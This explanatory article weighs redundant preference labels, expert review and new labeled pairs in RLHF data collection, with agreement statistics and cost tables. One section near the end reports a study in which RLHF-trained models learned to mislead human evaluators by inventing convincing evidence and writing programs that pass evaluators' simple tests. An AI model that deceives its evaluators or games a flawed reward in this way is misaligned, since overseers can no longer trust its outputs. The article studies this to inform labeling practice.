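# Spending an annotation budget on redundant labels or expert review

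## The budget choice in preference labeling

Preference labeling means paying people to compare an AI system's outputs and record which one they think is better. Developers use these labels in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains language models toward qualities that nobody knows how to write as a formula, such as helpfulness or good style. The labels are noisy because people misread, get tired and want different things. A team with a fixed annotation budget must therefore choose between paying several people to judge the same comparison, paying someone more senior to check it, and paying for labels on new comparisons.

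### From a comparison to a reward score

The unit of work is the preference pair, a prompt with two AI responses from which a rater picks the better one. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai et al., 2022), crowdworkers (people who do small paid tasks online) chatted with a model built by the AI company Anthropic. At each turn they chose the more helpful and honest of two candidate replies, and the conversation continued from there. OpenAI trained its InstructGPT models on rankings instead, as described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022). Labelers ranked four to nine responses to a prompt, which produced 6 to 36 pairs at a time. These pairs overlap heavily, and when the team shuffled them all into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass.

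A reward model is a model trained on preference labels to score responses. Its scores then guide the training of another model. Most teams fit it with the Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B)

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two responses, and sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The chance that a rater prefers A depends only on how far A's score is above B's. The chance is 50% when the scores are equal, 73% when A leads by one point, 88% when it leads by two, and 98% when it leads by four.

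Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) derives the penalty for each pair as −log sigmoid(r_chosen − r_rejected). Suppose the model currently scores A two points above B. If the rater chose A, the penalty is 0.13. If the rater chose B, it is 2.13, and training lowers A's score and raises B's. The rater's reason does not enter the calculation, so choosing B by accident has the same effect as choosing it after careful thought. Raters often record how strongly they prefer a response on a five- or eight-point scale, but according to Lambert, teams commonly reduce this to a choice between A and B before training.

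The formula allows for some disagreement, since it predicts that raters will split when two responses are close, but it doesn't account for careless answers on easy pairs. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) ran into this problem in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, when they trained game-playing and simulated robotic agents on human comparisons of short video clips. They assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random, which caps the predicted probability at 95% however far apart the scores are.

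### Where the next dollar can go

Say that one ordinary rater, meaning a trained annotator without specialist knowledge or review duties, has labeled a pair, and there is money left over. The team can buy one of these:

- Another ordinary label on the same pair. Labels that different raters give independently to one item are redundant labels, and the usual way to combine them is a majority vote, which keeps the answer that most raters gave.
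- An expert review of the pair. The expert reviewer is a senior annotator or subject specialist who checks or replaces the label at a higher rate. The price ratio is the cost of one such review divided by the cost of one ordinary label.
- A label on a new pair. The team then pays for the label and also the item cost, which is whatever it takes to produce the prompt and the two responses before anyone labels them.

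Extra labels and expert review both improve the label on a pair already in the dataset. Labeling a new pair leaves any mistakes in the existing labels uncorrected but gives the reward model a different comparison to learn from.

Projects have made quite different choices. Bai and colleagues did not filter their crowdworkers by label quality. They hoped, but did not show, that varied data and the wisdom of the crowd would be about as useful as a smaller dataset with more checking. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, required three to five independent annotators for each of more than 40,000 pairs, and asked for a relevant degree or work experience on the scientific and coding items. MultiPref, a public dataset of about 10,000 pairs, has two labels per pair from crowdworkers and two from people with a graduate degree in the subject. *ResponseRank* (2025) used MultiPref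 to test a training method but drew one of the four labels at random for each pair, because it treats a single label per pair as typical of RLHF data collection.

### Mistakes and real differences

The annotation budget is meant to buy better labels, so it matters what counts as a bad one. *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes annotation errors, which are labels given for invalid reasons, from label variation, where people give different labels for valid reasons.

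They also found a way to tell the two apart. Four annotators judged whether one sentence follows from another, on 500 items chosen because earlier annotators had disagreed about them, and wrote a one-sentence explanation for every label. At least a month later the same four people read all the explanations without names attached, their own included, and marked the ones that made sense. A label counted as an error if none of the people who had given it still stood by their explanation. By that test 129 of 878 labels were errors, or about 15%. Removing them raised agreement from 0.35 to 0.50 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Much of the disagreement was therefore still there after the annotators had taken back what they themselves regarded as mistakes. (The test cannot catch a mistake that its author still believes in, so 15% may well be too low.)

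Preference pairs leave even more room for honest disagreement. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that raters clearly diverged on 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% of those in HelpSteer2, an earlier dataset in the HelpSteer series. They coded samples of these pairs for likely causes, allowing more than one per pair. Response length played a part in 38% of the MultiPref sample and 44% of the HelpSteer2 sample, vague prompts in 20% and 22%, and errors in the responses, which one rater may catch and another miss, in 14% and 24%. One prompt asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift. Raters had to choose between answers of 356 and 53 words, and it is hard to see what an expert could correct there.

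Sometimes the rater has no settled preference to report. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that people often make up an answer on the spot, as survey researchers have long known. Removing the most inconsistent annotators from existing data flipped the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. An experiment in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) also found inconsistent preferences. Ten people compared responses to questions from their own ChatGPT histories, then judged the same pairs again three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response in 51 of 75 cases, or 68%. The figure was 74% when the first preference had been strong and 59% when it had been slight. Seventy-five comparisons is a small sample, but these people were judging what they themselves would like to receive, so ignorance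 of what the user wanted cannot explain the inconsistency.

A statement such as "our raters are 70% accurate" is therefore incomplete unless it names the reference label, the label that counts as correct when the team measures accuracy. The reference might come from a large panel, a written policy, a fact that one can look up, or an expert. A different reference can give the same raters a different accuracy, even if they label exactly as before. Even experts, the obvious choice of reference, can disagree on principle. In mental health safety testing, *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) traces disagreement between experts to the different frameworks they work from. A team that uses one of those experts as its reference also chooses that expert's framework, perhaps without noticing.

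### Measuring agreement

A team without reference labels can at least measure how often its raters agree with each other. Raw agreement is the share of items on which two raters gave the same label. It flatters the raters, because two people tossing coins over a choice between A and B will agree half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

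Chance agreement is how often the two would agree if each picked at random but kept their usual share of A's and B's. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. Take two raters who label the same 100 pairs:

| | Rater 2 picks A | Rater 2 picks B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 picks A | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Rater 1 picks B | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

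The two raters agree on 40 + 30 = 70 of the 100 pairs, so raw agreement is 70%. Rater 1 picks A half the time and Rater 2 picks it 60% of the time, so chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.5. Kappa is then (0.7 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.4. Fleiss' kappa applies the same correction to more than two raters.

Kappa can be near zero despite high agreement when nearly every answer is the same. In one check of test materials for *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark on the use of remembered preferences, two annotators agreed on 97.75% of their judgments, but kappa was −0.010. Because they gave the same answer almost every time, the agreement expected by chance was 97.77%. Preference pairs mostly avoid this problem if the team shuffles which response appears as A. Each side then wins about half the time, so chance agreement is close to 50% and kappa is roughly twice the raw agreement, minus one.

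No agreement measure can establish who is right, because two raters who are both misled by a confident wrong answer will agree perfectly.

### How noisy the labels are

Early RLHF projects published agreement rates that people still cite. Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI reported that the labelers who produced their training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, and that a separate group who produced none of it agreed 77.3% of the time. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic reported about 63%, which they called poor. The Anthropic figure measures agreement between researchers and crowdworkers, while the OpenAI figures measure agreement among labelers, so the gap is weaker evidence of a difference in workforce quality than it seems.

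More recent projects with better-qualified raters have reported agreement not far above this range. Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, hired 16 experts with at least a master's degree to compare long research reports written by AI. Three of them labeled each of 5,651 pairs. Any two agreed 71.4% of the time, all three agreed on 57.8% of pairs, and Fleiss' kappa was 0.428. Agreement was highest on law and regulation, with a kappa of 0.503, and lowest on the arts, at 0.348. Some of this disagreement was by design, because the team kept only the two best reports for each question, which made them hard to compare. But *GDPval* (2025), a benchmark of real tasks from many occupations, found nearly the same agreement rate, 71%, among experts in the relevant occupation who spent over an hour on the average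 comparison.

Clear criteria seem to help annotators agree. *LegalRewardBench* (2026) reports about 80% agreement on legal answers when annotators used a rubric, though only 5% of its 1,331 pairs were checked this way. *Reward Lightning* (2026), a video generation project, repeated calibration rounds until agreement among its annotators stabilized, then measured a kappa of 0.68 on 1,000 video pairs.

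Some published agreement figures are much higher. Wang and colleagues report a weighted kappa, which penalizes large disagreements more than small ones, of 0.890 for HelpSteer3-Preference. They calculated it after keeping only the three labels per pair that agreed best and discarding pairs on which even those three were far apart. They report 0.878 for HelpSteer2-Preference, which was filtered similarly. Zhang and colleagues calculated 0.389 for HelpSteer2 using all the annotations. Their labels were not identical, since they inferred each preference from separate helpfulness scores, but filtering probably accounts for much of the difference. Someone deciding how many labels to buy needs the lower figure, because the higher one describes only the data left after filtering.

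### A running example

To illustrate the budget choice, suppose an ordinary rater matches the reference label 70% of the time, an expert reviewer matches it 90% of the time, and one expert review costs as much as four ordinary labels. These values are hypothetical, and actual prices and accuracies vary a great deal from task to task.

Published agreement rates offer a rough check on the example's accuracies of 70% for an ordinary rater and 90% for an expert. Suppose that raters make mistakes independently and that all pairs are equally hard. Two raters then agree when both are right or both are wrong. An ordinary rater and an expert would agree 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 66% of the time, close to the 63% that Bai and colleagues found between crowdworkers and researchers. Two ordinary raters would agree only 58% of the time, well below the 72.6% among OpenAI's labelers, who would have to be right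 about 84% of the time to agree that often. Two experts would agree 82% of the time, more often than the experts in Lv and colleagues' study did. The example may therefore somewhat understate the accuracy of ordinary raters and overstate that of experts, both of which favor expert review. However, the 84% is probably too high, because real raters tend to make mistakes on the same items, which raises agreement without making anyone more accurate.

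If a team has 1,000 pairs with one ordinary label each, about 300 of the labels are wrong, and nobody knows which. With enough money for another 1,000 ordinary labels, the team could get a second label on every pair or an expert review of 250 of them. If producing a pair costs as much as labeling it, the team could instead add 500 new labeled pairs, about 150 of them with the wrong label.

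## Which errors additional raters remove

Additional raters remove mistakes that different people make on different items. If one rater misreads a prompt and two others read it properly, the two outvote the first. But if a response contains a false claim that all three believe, the majority label is still wrong. The value of redundant labels therefore depends on how often raters make the same mistake on the same item, which is much harder to measure than each rater's error rate.

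### Counting votes

In the running example, an ordinary rater matches the reference label 70% of the time. Suppose for now that raters err independently and that all pairs are equally hard. A majority of three is right if all three raters are right or if exactly two of them are:

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784

Three votes thus raise accuracy from 70% to 78.4%. The same calculation for more votes, and for weaker and stronger raters, gives these accuracies:

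| Votes per pair | Each rater right 60% of the time | 70% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0% | 70.0% | 80.0% |
| 3 | 64.8% | 78.4% | 89.6% |
| 5 | 68.3% | 83.7% | 94.2% |
| 7 | 71.0% | 87.4% | 96.7% |
| 9 | 73.3% | 90.1% | 98.0% |

Matching the example's 90% accurate expert takes nine votes from raters who are each 70% accurate. If the pair already has one label, the eight additional labels together cost twice as much as one expert review.

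Later votes also add less accuracy than earlier ones. For 70% raters, the second and third votes add 4.2 percentage points each, the fourth and fifth 2.6, and the sixth and seventh 1.9. Two more votes change the result only if the leading answer was ahead by a single vote and both new votes go against it, which happens less often as the number of votes grows. At some point the money is better spent on labeling new pairs.

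Less accurate raters need far more votes to reach the same majority-vote accuracy. The Marquis de Condorcet showed in 1785 that as voters are added, the majority becomes almost certain to be right if each voter is right more than half the time, and almost certain to be wrong if each is right less than half the time. *Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) derives a bound on the number of votes needed for a given accuracy, which grows in proportion to 1/(p − 0.5)², where p is the accuracy of one rater. By this bound, raters who are 60% accurate need four times as many votes as raters who are 70% accurate. The exact ratio is close to that, since reaching 90% accuracy takes about 40 votes from the 60% raters and nine from the 70% raters.

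If two 70% raters label the same 1,000 pairs, they agree on the right answer for about 490, agree on the wrong one for about 90, and split on about 420. Breaking the ties at random gets half of the split pairs right, so accuracy is still 70%, but the team now knows which pairs are in dispute. Adding a third label to only those pairs gives the same 78.4% accuracy as three labels on every pair, because a third vote cannot overturn two that agree. With 1,000 extra labels, the team could add a second label to about 700 pairs and a third where the first two disagree, for a gain of about 59 correct labels. Adding two labels to every pair would cover only 500 pairs and gain 42.

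### Weighting raters

Majority voting treats all raters as equally reliable. Suppose Rater 1 is right 90% of the time and Raters 2 and 3 are each right 60% of the time. A majority of the three is right 79.2% of the time, which is above their 70% average but below Rater 1's 90%, so the team would do better to use only Rater 1's labels.

If the team knew these accuracies, it could weight each vote by log(accuracy / (1 − accuracy)), which is the best rule when errors are independent. Rater 1 gets a weight of 2.20 and the others get 0.41 each, so the other two together cannot outvote Rater 1. When Rater 1 picks A and the other two pick B, the odds for A are 9 × (0.4/0.6)² = 4, or a probability of 80%.

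A team without reference labels does not know how accurate its raters are. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, solved this problem for patient records, where the true answer may never come to light. Applied to preference pairs, their algorithm works like this:

1. Guess the true labels, usually by majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as true and calculate each rater's error rates. There are two rates per rater, one for pairs where A is better and one for pairs where B is better, so a habit of favoring A shows up as a difference between them.
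3. Use the error rates to recalculate the labels. For each pair, the probability that A is better is proportional to the overall share of pairs where A is better, multiplied by each rater's probability of giving the label they gave if A is indeed better. Do the same for B and scale the two results so that they add up to 1.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers settle. A pair that is 80% likely to be an A now counts in step 2 as 0.8 of an A and 0.2 of a B.

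In the three-rater example, Rater 1 agrees with the initial majority on 82% of pairs, and Raters 2 and 3 each agree with it on 76%. These figures overstate the accuracy of Raters 2 and 3 because their own labels help form the majority. At first the algorithm still chooses their label when they outvote Rater 1. Given a large number of pairs, it switches to Rater 1's label in the sixth round, but its accuracy estimates need many more rounds to get close to the true values. Dawid and Skene themselves called the method slow but sure. *Error Rate Bounds and Iterative Weighted Majority Voting for Crowdsourcing* (2014) describes a quicker alternative that weights raters only once, by their agreement with the majority. In this example, it would not change any labels.

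Labels alone can reveal who is accurate through the pattern of agreement between raters. Rater 1 agrees with each of the other two on 58% of pairs, while those two agree with each other on only 52%. If raters are better than chance and err independently, only accuracies of 90%, 60% and 60% produce that pattern. Two raters would not be enough, since many combinations of accuracies lead to the same agreement rate. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) shows that three informative raters suffice more generally, although a given run of the algorithm can stop short of the best solution.

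Weighting raters' votes works better than counting them equally when raters differ a lot in accuracy. With three raters, symmetric weights change the result only if the best rater's weight exceeds the other two combined, which is not the case for accuracies of 75%, 70% and 65%. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) is mainly about AI judges that share errors, but it includes a simulation of six judges that do not. In that simulation, learned weights helped when the judges were uneven but added little when all of them were strong.

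*Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) reports a simulation with five expert annotators, five mediocre ones and two adversarial ones. With three labels per item, majority voting was right 81.2% of the time and Dawid-Skene 88.2%. With seven labels, the figures were 91.0% and 97.0%. Replacing the adversarial annotators with mediocre ones cut Dawid-Skene's advantage at three labels from 7.0 points to 3.3, so about half of it came from discounting people whom a real team might dismiss. The advantage was largest, at 8.7 to 10.8 points, when annotators' error rates depended on which answer was correct. With three labels, a simpler rule that gave each annotator a single reliability weight did hardly better than majority voting.

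GLAD, a later method, also estimates how difficult each item is, as *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) explains. It sets the probability of a correct label at 1 / (1 + e^(−αβ)), where α is the rater's ability and β is how easy the item is. MACE, also a later method, is designed to find spammers, according to *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models* (2026), and assumes that an annotator either gives the true label or produces noise. All these methods assume that each item has one right answer. On a question of taste, they give a low weight to a rater with an unusual but sincere preference, as if that person were careless.

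### How many non-experts matched one expert

The classic comparison of redundant labels with expert labels is *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?* (Snow, O'Connor and colleagues, 2008). Snow and colleagues took five language tasks that already had expert labels and bought ten labels per item on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs.

| Task | Ten non-experts | Expert comparison | Non-experts needed to match one expert |
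|---|---|---|---|
| Rate headlines on seven emotional scales | Correlation of 0.694 | 0.603 | 4 on average |
| Rate the similarity of two words | Correlation of 0.952 | 0.958 in an earlier study | Ten came close |
| Judge whether one sentence follows from another | 89.7% accuracy | 91% to 96% agreement | More than ten |
| Say which of two events came first | 94% accuracy | None for this version of the task | Unknown |
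| Pick the meaning of the word "president" | 99.4% accuracy | None | Unknown |

Matching one expert on headlines took four non-experts on average, but the number varied widely. Two were enough for anger, disgust and sadness, but it took five for whether the headline was positive or negative, seven for joy and nine for surprise. For fear, even ten did not match one expert. In the "president" task, the crowd disagreed with the expert label on only one of 177 items, by a vote of nine to one, and the expert label was wrong.

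Snow and colleagues also weighted raters by reliability, which they measured on items with expert labels instead of inferring it from agreement. This raised accuracy by an average of 4.0% on the sentence task and 3.4% on the event task. The method only works if each rater has labeled enough of these items. Many workers on the sentence task labeled only 20 items, and for a rater who is right 70% of the time, an accuracy estimate from 20 items has a standard error of about 10 percentage points.

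In another experiment, a simple program was trained to predict the emotions in headlines. On five of the seven scales, it did better when trained on one non-expert label per headline than on a single expert's labels. The suggested explanation is that a single expert's personal leanings affect the whole dataset, whereas the non-expert labels came from several people whose leanings partly cancel out. Leanings that most people share do not cancel out.

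### When raters make the same mistakes

Now suppose that raters are right 80% of the time on four fifths of the pairs and only 30% of the time on the remaining fifth, where the worse response looks better. Their average accuracy is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 70%, as before. A majority of five is right on 94.2% of the ordinary pairs but only 16.3% of the misleading ones, so its overall accuracy is 78.6%.

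| Votes per pair | Independent errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| 3 | 78.4% | 76.0% |
| 5 | 83.7% | 78.6% |
| 7 | 87.4% | 79.9% |
| 9 | 90.1% | 80.4% |
| 13 | 93.8% | 80.7% |
| No limit | 100% | 80.0% |

Accuracy peaks at 80.7% with 13 votes and then falls toward 80%, because larger panels get fewer of the misleading pairs right by luck. The first two extra votes still add most of the accuracy they added when errors were independent, but later votes add little. If the team again adds a third label only where two raters disagree, 1,000 extra labels now produce about 45 more correct labels instead of 59.

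Aksu proves that shared errors limit the accuracy that voting can reach exactly when they can push raters' accuracy below 50% on some items. If raters were right 55% of the time on the difficult fifth of pairs, enough votes would get those right too, but reaching 90% accuracy on them would take about 160 votes per pair.

Shared errors inflate agreement rates. In the shared-error example, two raters agree on 66% of pairs instead of 58%, and a team that assumed independence would calculate that its raters are right 78% of the time. Shared errors also make unanimous votes less trustworthy. When five raters all agree in this example, they are wrong 11% of the time, compared with 1.4% if their errors were independent.

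Dawid-Skene cannot correct errors that most raters share, because it too infers accuracy from agreement. A misleading pair on which 70% of raters choose the wrong response has the same vote split as an ordinary pair on which 70% choose the right one. Telling them apart requires information other than the votes, such as a reference label.

### Evidence that preference raters share errors

Raters share some leanings. Much of the evidence comes from arenas, websites where visitors see two anonymous AI answers and vote for one. In *RSI Arena* (2026), the longer answer won 72% of 999 decisive votes. Its share rose from 57% when the two answers were nearly the same length to 81% when one was more than 6.7 times as long as the other. Lists and bold text had larger effects than length in a model that included all three. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) analyzed about 137,000 French votes and found that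 bold text and a varied vocabulary were most consistently associated with winning.

These figures do not show that the voters were wrong, since a longer answer may well be the better one. Raters also don't judge only by surface features. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found that length had a large effect on votes on answers to research questions, but that voters also penalized answers whose citations did not match the reference list. Still, if a preference for length leads one rater to choose the worse response, it will probably lead others to choose it too.

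Inconsistent raters can shift average ratings as well as add random noise. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent annotators, mean ratings moved by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. If those annotators had added only random noise, the means would have stayed roughly the same. Working conditions could be one source of shared error, since preference raters often work in the same managed production system. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) makes this argument and proposes ways to test it, but does not measure the effect.

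The evidence on missed factual errors is more direct. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, had language models write summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. Hidden instructions made some of the outputs cautious and others assertive. Crowdworkers marked the errors in 1,500 outputs, and the researchers carefully checked 300 themselves. Leaving out refusals, the two groups found factual errors in these shares of outputs:

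| Style of the output | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No style instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The researchers found more factual errors in the assertive outputs than in any other style, while the crowdworkers found the fewest there. Carelessness is an unlikely explanation, because in an earlier part of the study with similar methods, crowdworkers gave the lower rating to a response written for a different prompt more than 97% of the time. The disagreement remained even though the crowdworkers' label for each output was the most common answer among about four annotations. The researchers acknowledge that their own labels are an imperfect reference, and 300 outputs across five styles is a small sample, but the 22-point gap on assertive outputs is hard to attribute to chance.

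Assertiveness also had a correlation of 0.68 with the overall quality scores that a separate group of crowdworkers gave, and overall quality is closer to what preference raters judge. Better responses may sound more confident, which could explain part of the correlation. In the same study, though, factual errors lowered the overall scores much less than refusals did. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) found something similar in a small check of people's own conversations with AI. Nine of 12 responses with factual claims contained at least one error, and in two cases the user chose the option with the most errors.

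Some errors are much easier to miss than others. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed each of 800 crowdworkers one AI-written moral judgment with its reasoning and asked whether the reasoning contained an error. The team had planted errors in most of the texts. People reported an error in 69.0% of texts with a contradiction and 66.3% of those with an invented detail, but in only 39.4% of those missing a necessary step. They also reported one in 15.5% of the texts without a planted error. Confident wording lowered the overall reporting rate from 47.0% to 40.5%.

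If every text of a given kind were equally hard, a majority vote of five readers would catch 82% of the contradictions, up from 69% for a single reader, but only 31% of the omissions, down from 39%. The study did not collect preference labels, however, and some readers may have thought the missing step too obvious to mention.

RLHF can make shared errors more common. If most raters have the same blind spot, their labels pass it on to the reward model, and training then rewards responses that exploit it. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether this happens in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained one model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs, then asked people to judge outputs from before and after RLHF without saying which was which. Thirty-five evaluators, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, judged the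 answers, and ten experienced student programmers judged the programs. They had three minutes per answer or ten per program, and earned more for correct judgments.

For the reading questions, the team tried one reward model trained on human judgments of similar answers and another trained on general preferences from Chatbot Arena. For the programs, the model was rewarded for passing the two simplest tests, because a pilot study found that people rely on a few simple tests of their own. The third column of the table covers questions that both versions of the model got wrong.

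| Task and reward | Judgments that were wrong, before → after RLHF | Wrong outputs that evaluators approved | Evaluators whose error rate rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of similar answers | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% | 71% |
| Reading, general preferences | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 76% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% | 90% |

RLHF raised evaluators' approval by 6 to 14 points but barely changed the share of correct outputs. Most evaluators got worse at judging correctness, so a few gullible people do not explain the result. They tried as hard as before, using the full three minutes on the reading questions both times and spending slightly longer on the programs from the RLHF model. After RLHF, the reading model argued more consistently and invented more convincing evidence. The programs became harder to read but passed the evaluators'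 own tests more often. When the team rewarded true correctness instead, approval of wrong outputs rose much less, which points to the flawed reward as the cause.

The evaluators judged single outputs under time pressure, and the models were small even for 2024, so the exact rates may not carry over to preference pairs today, but the consequences for voting are still serious. At the rates in the first row of the table, if every wrong answer is equally convincing, a majority of five would approve 33% of wrong answers before RLHF, compared with 41% for a single evaluator. After RLHF, the majority would approve 77%, compared with 65% for a single evaluator.

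## Labeling an item again or labeling a new one

If unlabeled pairs are free, labeling one pair three times costs as much as labeling three pairs once. Labeling each pair three times gives more accurate majority labels, but the model can still end up worse because it has only a third as many pairs to learn from. A reward model has to fit thousands of comparisons at once, so if raters err at random, their mistakes push its scores in different directions and partly cancel out, as they do in a vote.

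Whether to relabel an item or label a new one depends on the model. Lin, Mausam and Weld (2014), in *To Re(label), or Not To Re(label)*, describe a program that learns to identify senior citizens from labeled examples. Everyone over 65 should count as a senior citizen, but some of the labels are wrong. If the program can only choose a single cut-off age, it will probably end up near 65 anyway, and what it needs most is more examples of people around that age. If it can divide the ages into any number of ranges, it can fit every wrong label, so it needs accurate labels more than new examples.

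### A rule of thumb

Suppose that each label is right with probability p and that the errors are random. Among 100 labels from 70% accurate raters, about 70 are right and 30 wrong, a surplus of 0.4 per label. In general the surplus is 2p − 1. Chance variation in the average of n labels shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so for the surplus to stand out equally clearly, the number of labels has to grow like this:

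labels needed ∝ 1 / (2p − 1)²

By this rule, a team with 70% accurate labels needs 6.25 times as many as a team with perfect labels, and a team with 60% accurate labels needs 25 times as many. Learning theorists have derived the same factor more formally, and it appears in a bound by Aslam and Decatur (1998) that Lin and colleagues use. The bound assumes that random errors flip a constant share of the labels, an assumption Lin and colleagues credit to Angluin and Laird (1988). The bound also has other terms, so the rule is only approximate.

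The rule implies that a pair whose label has accuracy p is worth (2p − 1)² perfectly labeled pairs. A pair with one 70% accurate label is therefore worth 0.16. The majority of three such labels is right 78.4% of the time, so a pair with three labels is worth 0.568² = 0.323, but it costs three times as much to label. That is 0.108 per label, compared with 0.16 for a single label, so labeling new pairs is the better use of the budget if the unlabeled pairs are free.

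If the pairs are not free, the team pays the item cost once per pair, however many labels it buys. The table shows what a budget of 1,000 ordinary labels buys from 70% accurate raters, measured in perfectly labeled pairs.

| Item cost, in labels | One label per pair | Three | Five | Seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 160 | 108 | 91 | 80 |
| 1 | 80 | 81 | 76 | 70 |
| 2 | 53 | 65 | 65 | 62 |
| 5 | 27 | 40 | 45 | 47 |

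One label and three labels break even when producing a pair costs about as much as labeling it once. The break-even point is lower if the team buys a third label only when the first two disagree, which gives the same accuracy for an average of 2.42 labels per pair instead of three. It also depends on how accurate the raters are:

| Accuracy of each rater | Break-even item cost, three labels on every pair | Break-even item cost, third label only after a split |
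|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.7 labels | 0.2 labels |
| 70% | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| 80% | 1.7 | 0.8 |
| 90% | 4.1 | 2.0 |

When pairs are free, single labels are better under the rule at every level of rater accuracy. A vote of three makes a pair at most 2.25 times as valuable. When raters are weak enough for a gain that large, the vote takes 2.5 labels on average, even if the team stops after two that agree.

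In the running example, the team has 1,000 pairs with one label each, worth 160 perfect labels, and can afford another 1,000 labels. If producing a pair costs as much as labeling it, the team could instead add 500 new labeled pairs, which would raise the total to 240. Adding second labels to existing pairs, and a third wherever the first two disagree, would raise it to about 270. If new pairs cost nothing to produce, labeling 1,000 of them would raise it to 320.

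All of this assumes that raters err independently, that every pair is equally hard, that new pairs are as informative as the old ones, and that the model averages errors out instead of memorizing them. Shared errors violate the first two assumptions. In the shared-error example from the previous section, a vote of three is right only 76% of the time, which would raise the break-even item cost from 1.0 to about 1.9 labels. But that calculation also overstates the value of the new pairs, since their labels would contain the same shared errors.

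### When repeated labels gave better models

Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis (2008), in *Get Another Label?*, tested the trade-off on 12 existing datasets in which every item has one of two answers. They hid the true answers and simulated the raters, making each label correct with probability p and wrong otherwise. They then trained decision trees, models that classify an item by applying a series of simple tests to it, and measured accuracy on held-out items with correct labels.

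Their results agree with the rule of thumb when items are expensive. When raters were 60% accurate and an item cost as much as three labels, five labels per item beat one on 11 of the 12 datasets and tied on the other. Under the rule, five labels are worth about 1.7 times as much as one in this case.

When items were free, the results were mixed. On a dataset about mushrooms, with 100 items and 60% accurate raters, buying more labels for the same 100 items improved the tree more than labeling new ones. With 50 items and 80% accurate raters, new items were better. Sheng and colleagues explain the difference by the learning curve, which plots a model's accuracy against the number of training items. While the curve is steep, a new item helps a lot even if its label is unreliable. Once it flattens, better labels can help more. (A team can get a rough idea of where it stands by training once on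 half its data and once on all of it.)

The rule of thumb would have chosen new items in both mushroom experiments, so it failed in one of them. A likely reason, according to Lin and colleagues, is that decision trees easily fit noise. They simulated raters who were 75% accurate, with a budget of 500 labels, on artificial data with 50 features per item. Logistic regression, which can't easily fit irregular patterns, and a support vector machine did best with one label per item. Decision trees, random forests and nearest-neighbor classifiers, which can fit much more irregular patterns, did better with repeated labels. The advantage of repeated labels grew with the number of levels of questions allowed in the trees. It also grew for logistic regression as the number of features increased, so the type of model isn't the only factor.

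In Lin and colleagues' simulations, votes of up to five or seven helped most when raters were about 65% accurate, and votes of up to three helped most when they were somewhere between 65% and 75% accurate. They had expected repeated labels to help most when raters were barely better than chance. Voting does little for very weak raters, since three who are each right 55% of the time reach only 57.5% together, and very good raters leave few mistakes to correct. Bertram, Fürnkranz and Müller (2022), in *Quantity vs Quality*, added noise to a dataset of handwritten digits and found instead that repeated labels became more important as the noise increased. One possible reason for the difference is that the digits have ten possible answers instead of two. The correct answer can then win a vote even if most raters are wrong, because their wrong answers are spread over nine digits.

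The better choice also depends on the budget. Lin and colleagues found that, over the range they tested, repeated labels were better only at smaller budgets. With decision trees and 75% accurate raters, single labels overtook repeated labels at a budget of about 60,000 labels. With 55% accurate raters, they did so at about 4,000. Many errors in a small dataset can badly distort a tree, but a large dataset contains enough correct labels to outweigh them.

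This probably explains much of the apparent disagreement with Sheng and colleagues. Their datasets had at most 8,600 items, so with free items and decision trees, they were mostly working in the range where repeated labels still have a good chance of producing the better model. Even in that range, results vary by dataset. When Lin and colleagues simulated 55% accurate raters on 12 real datasets with a fixed budget, repeated labels produced the better model on only five.

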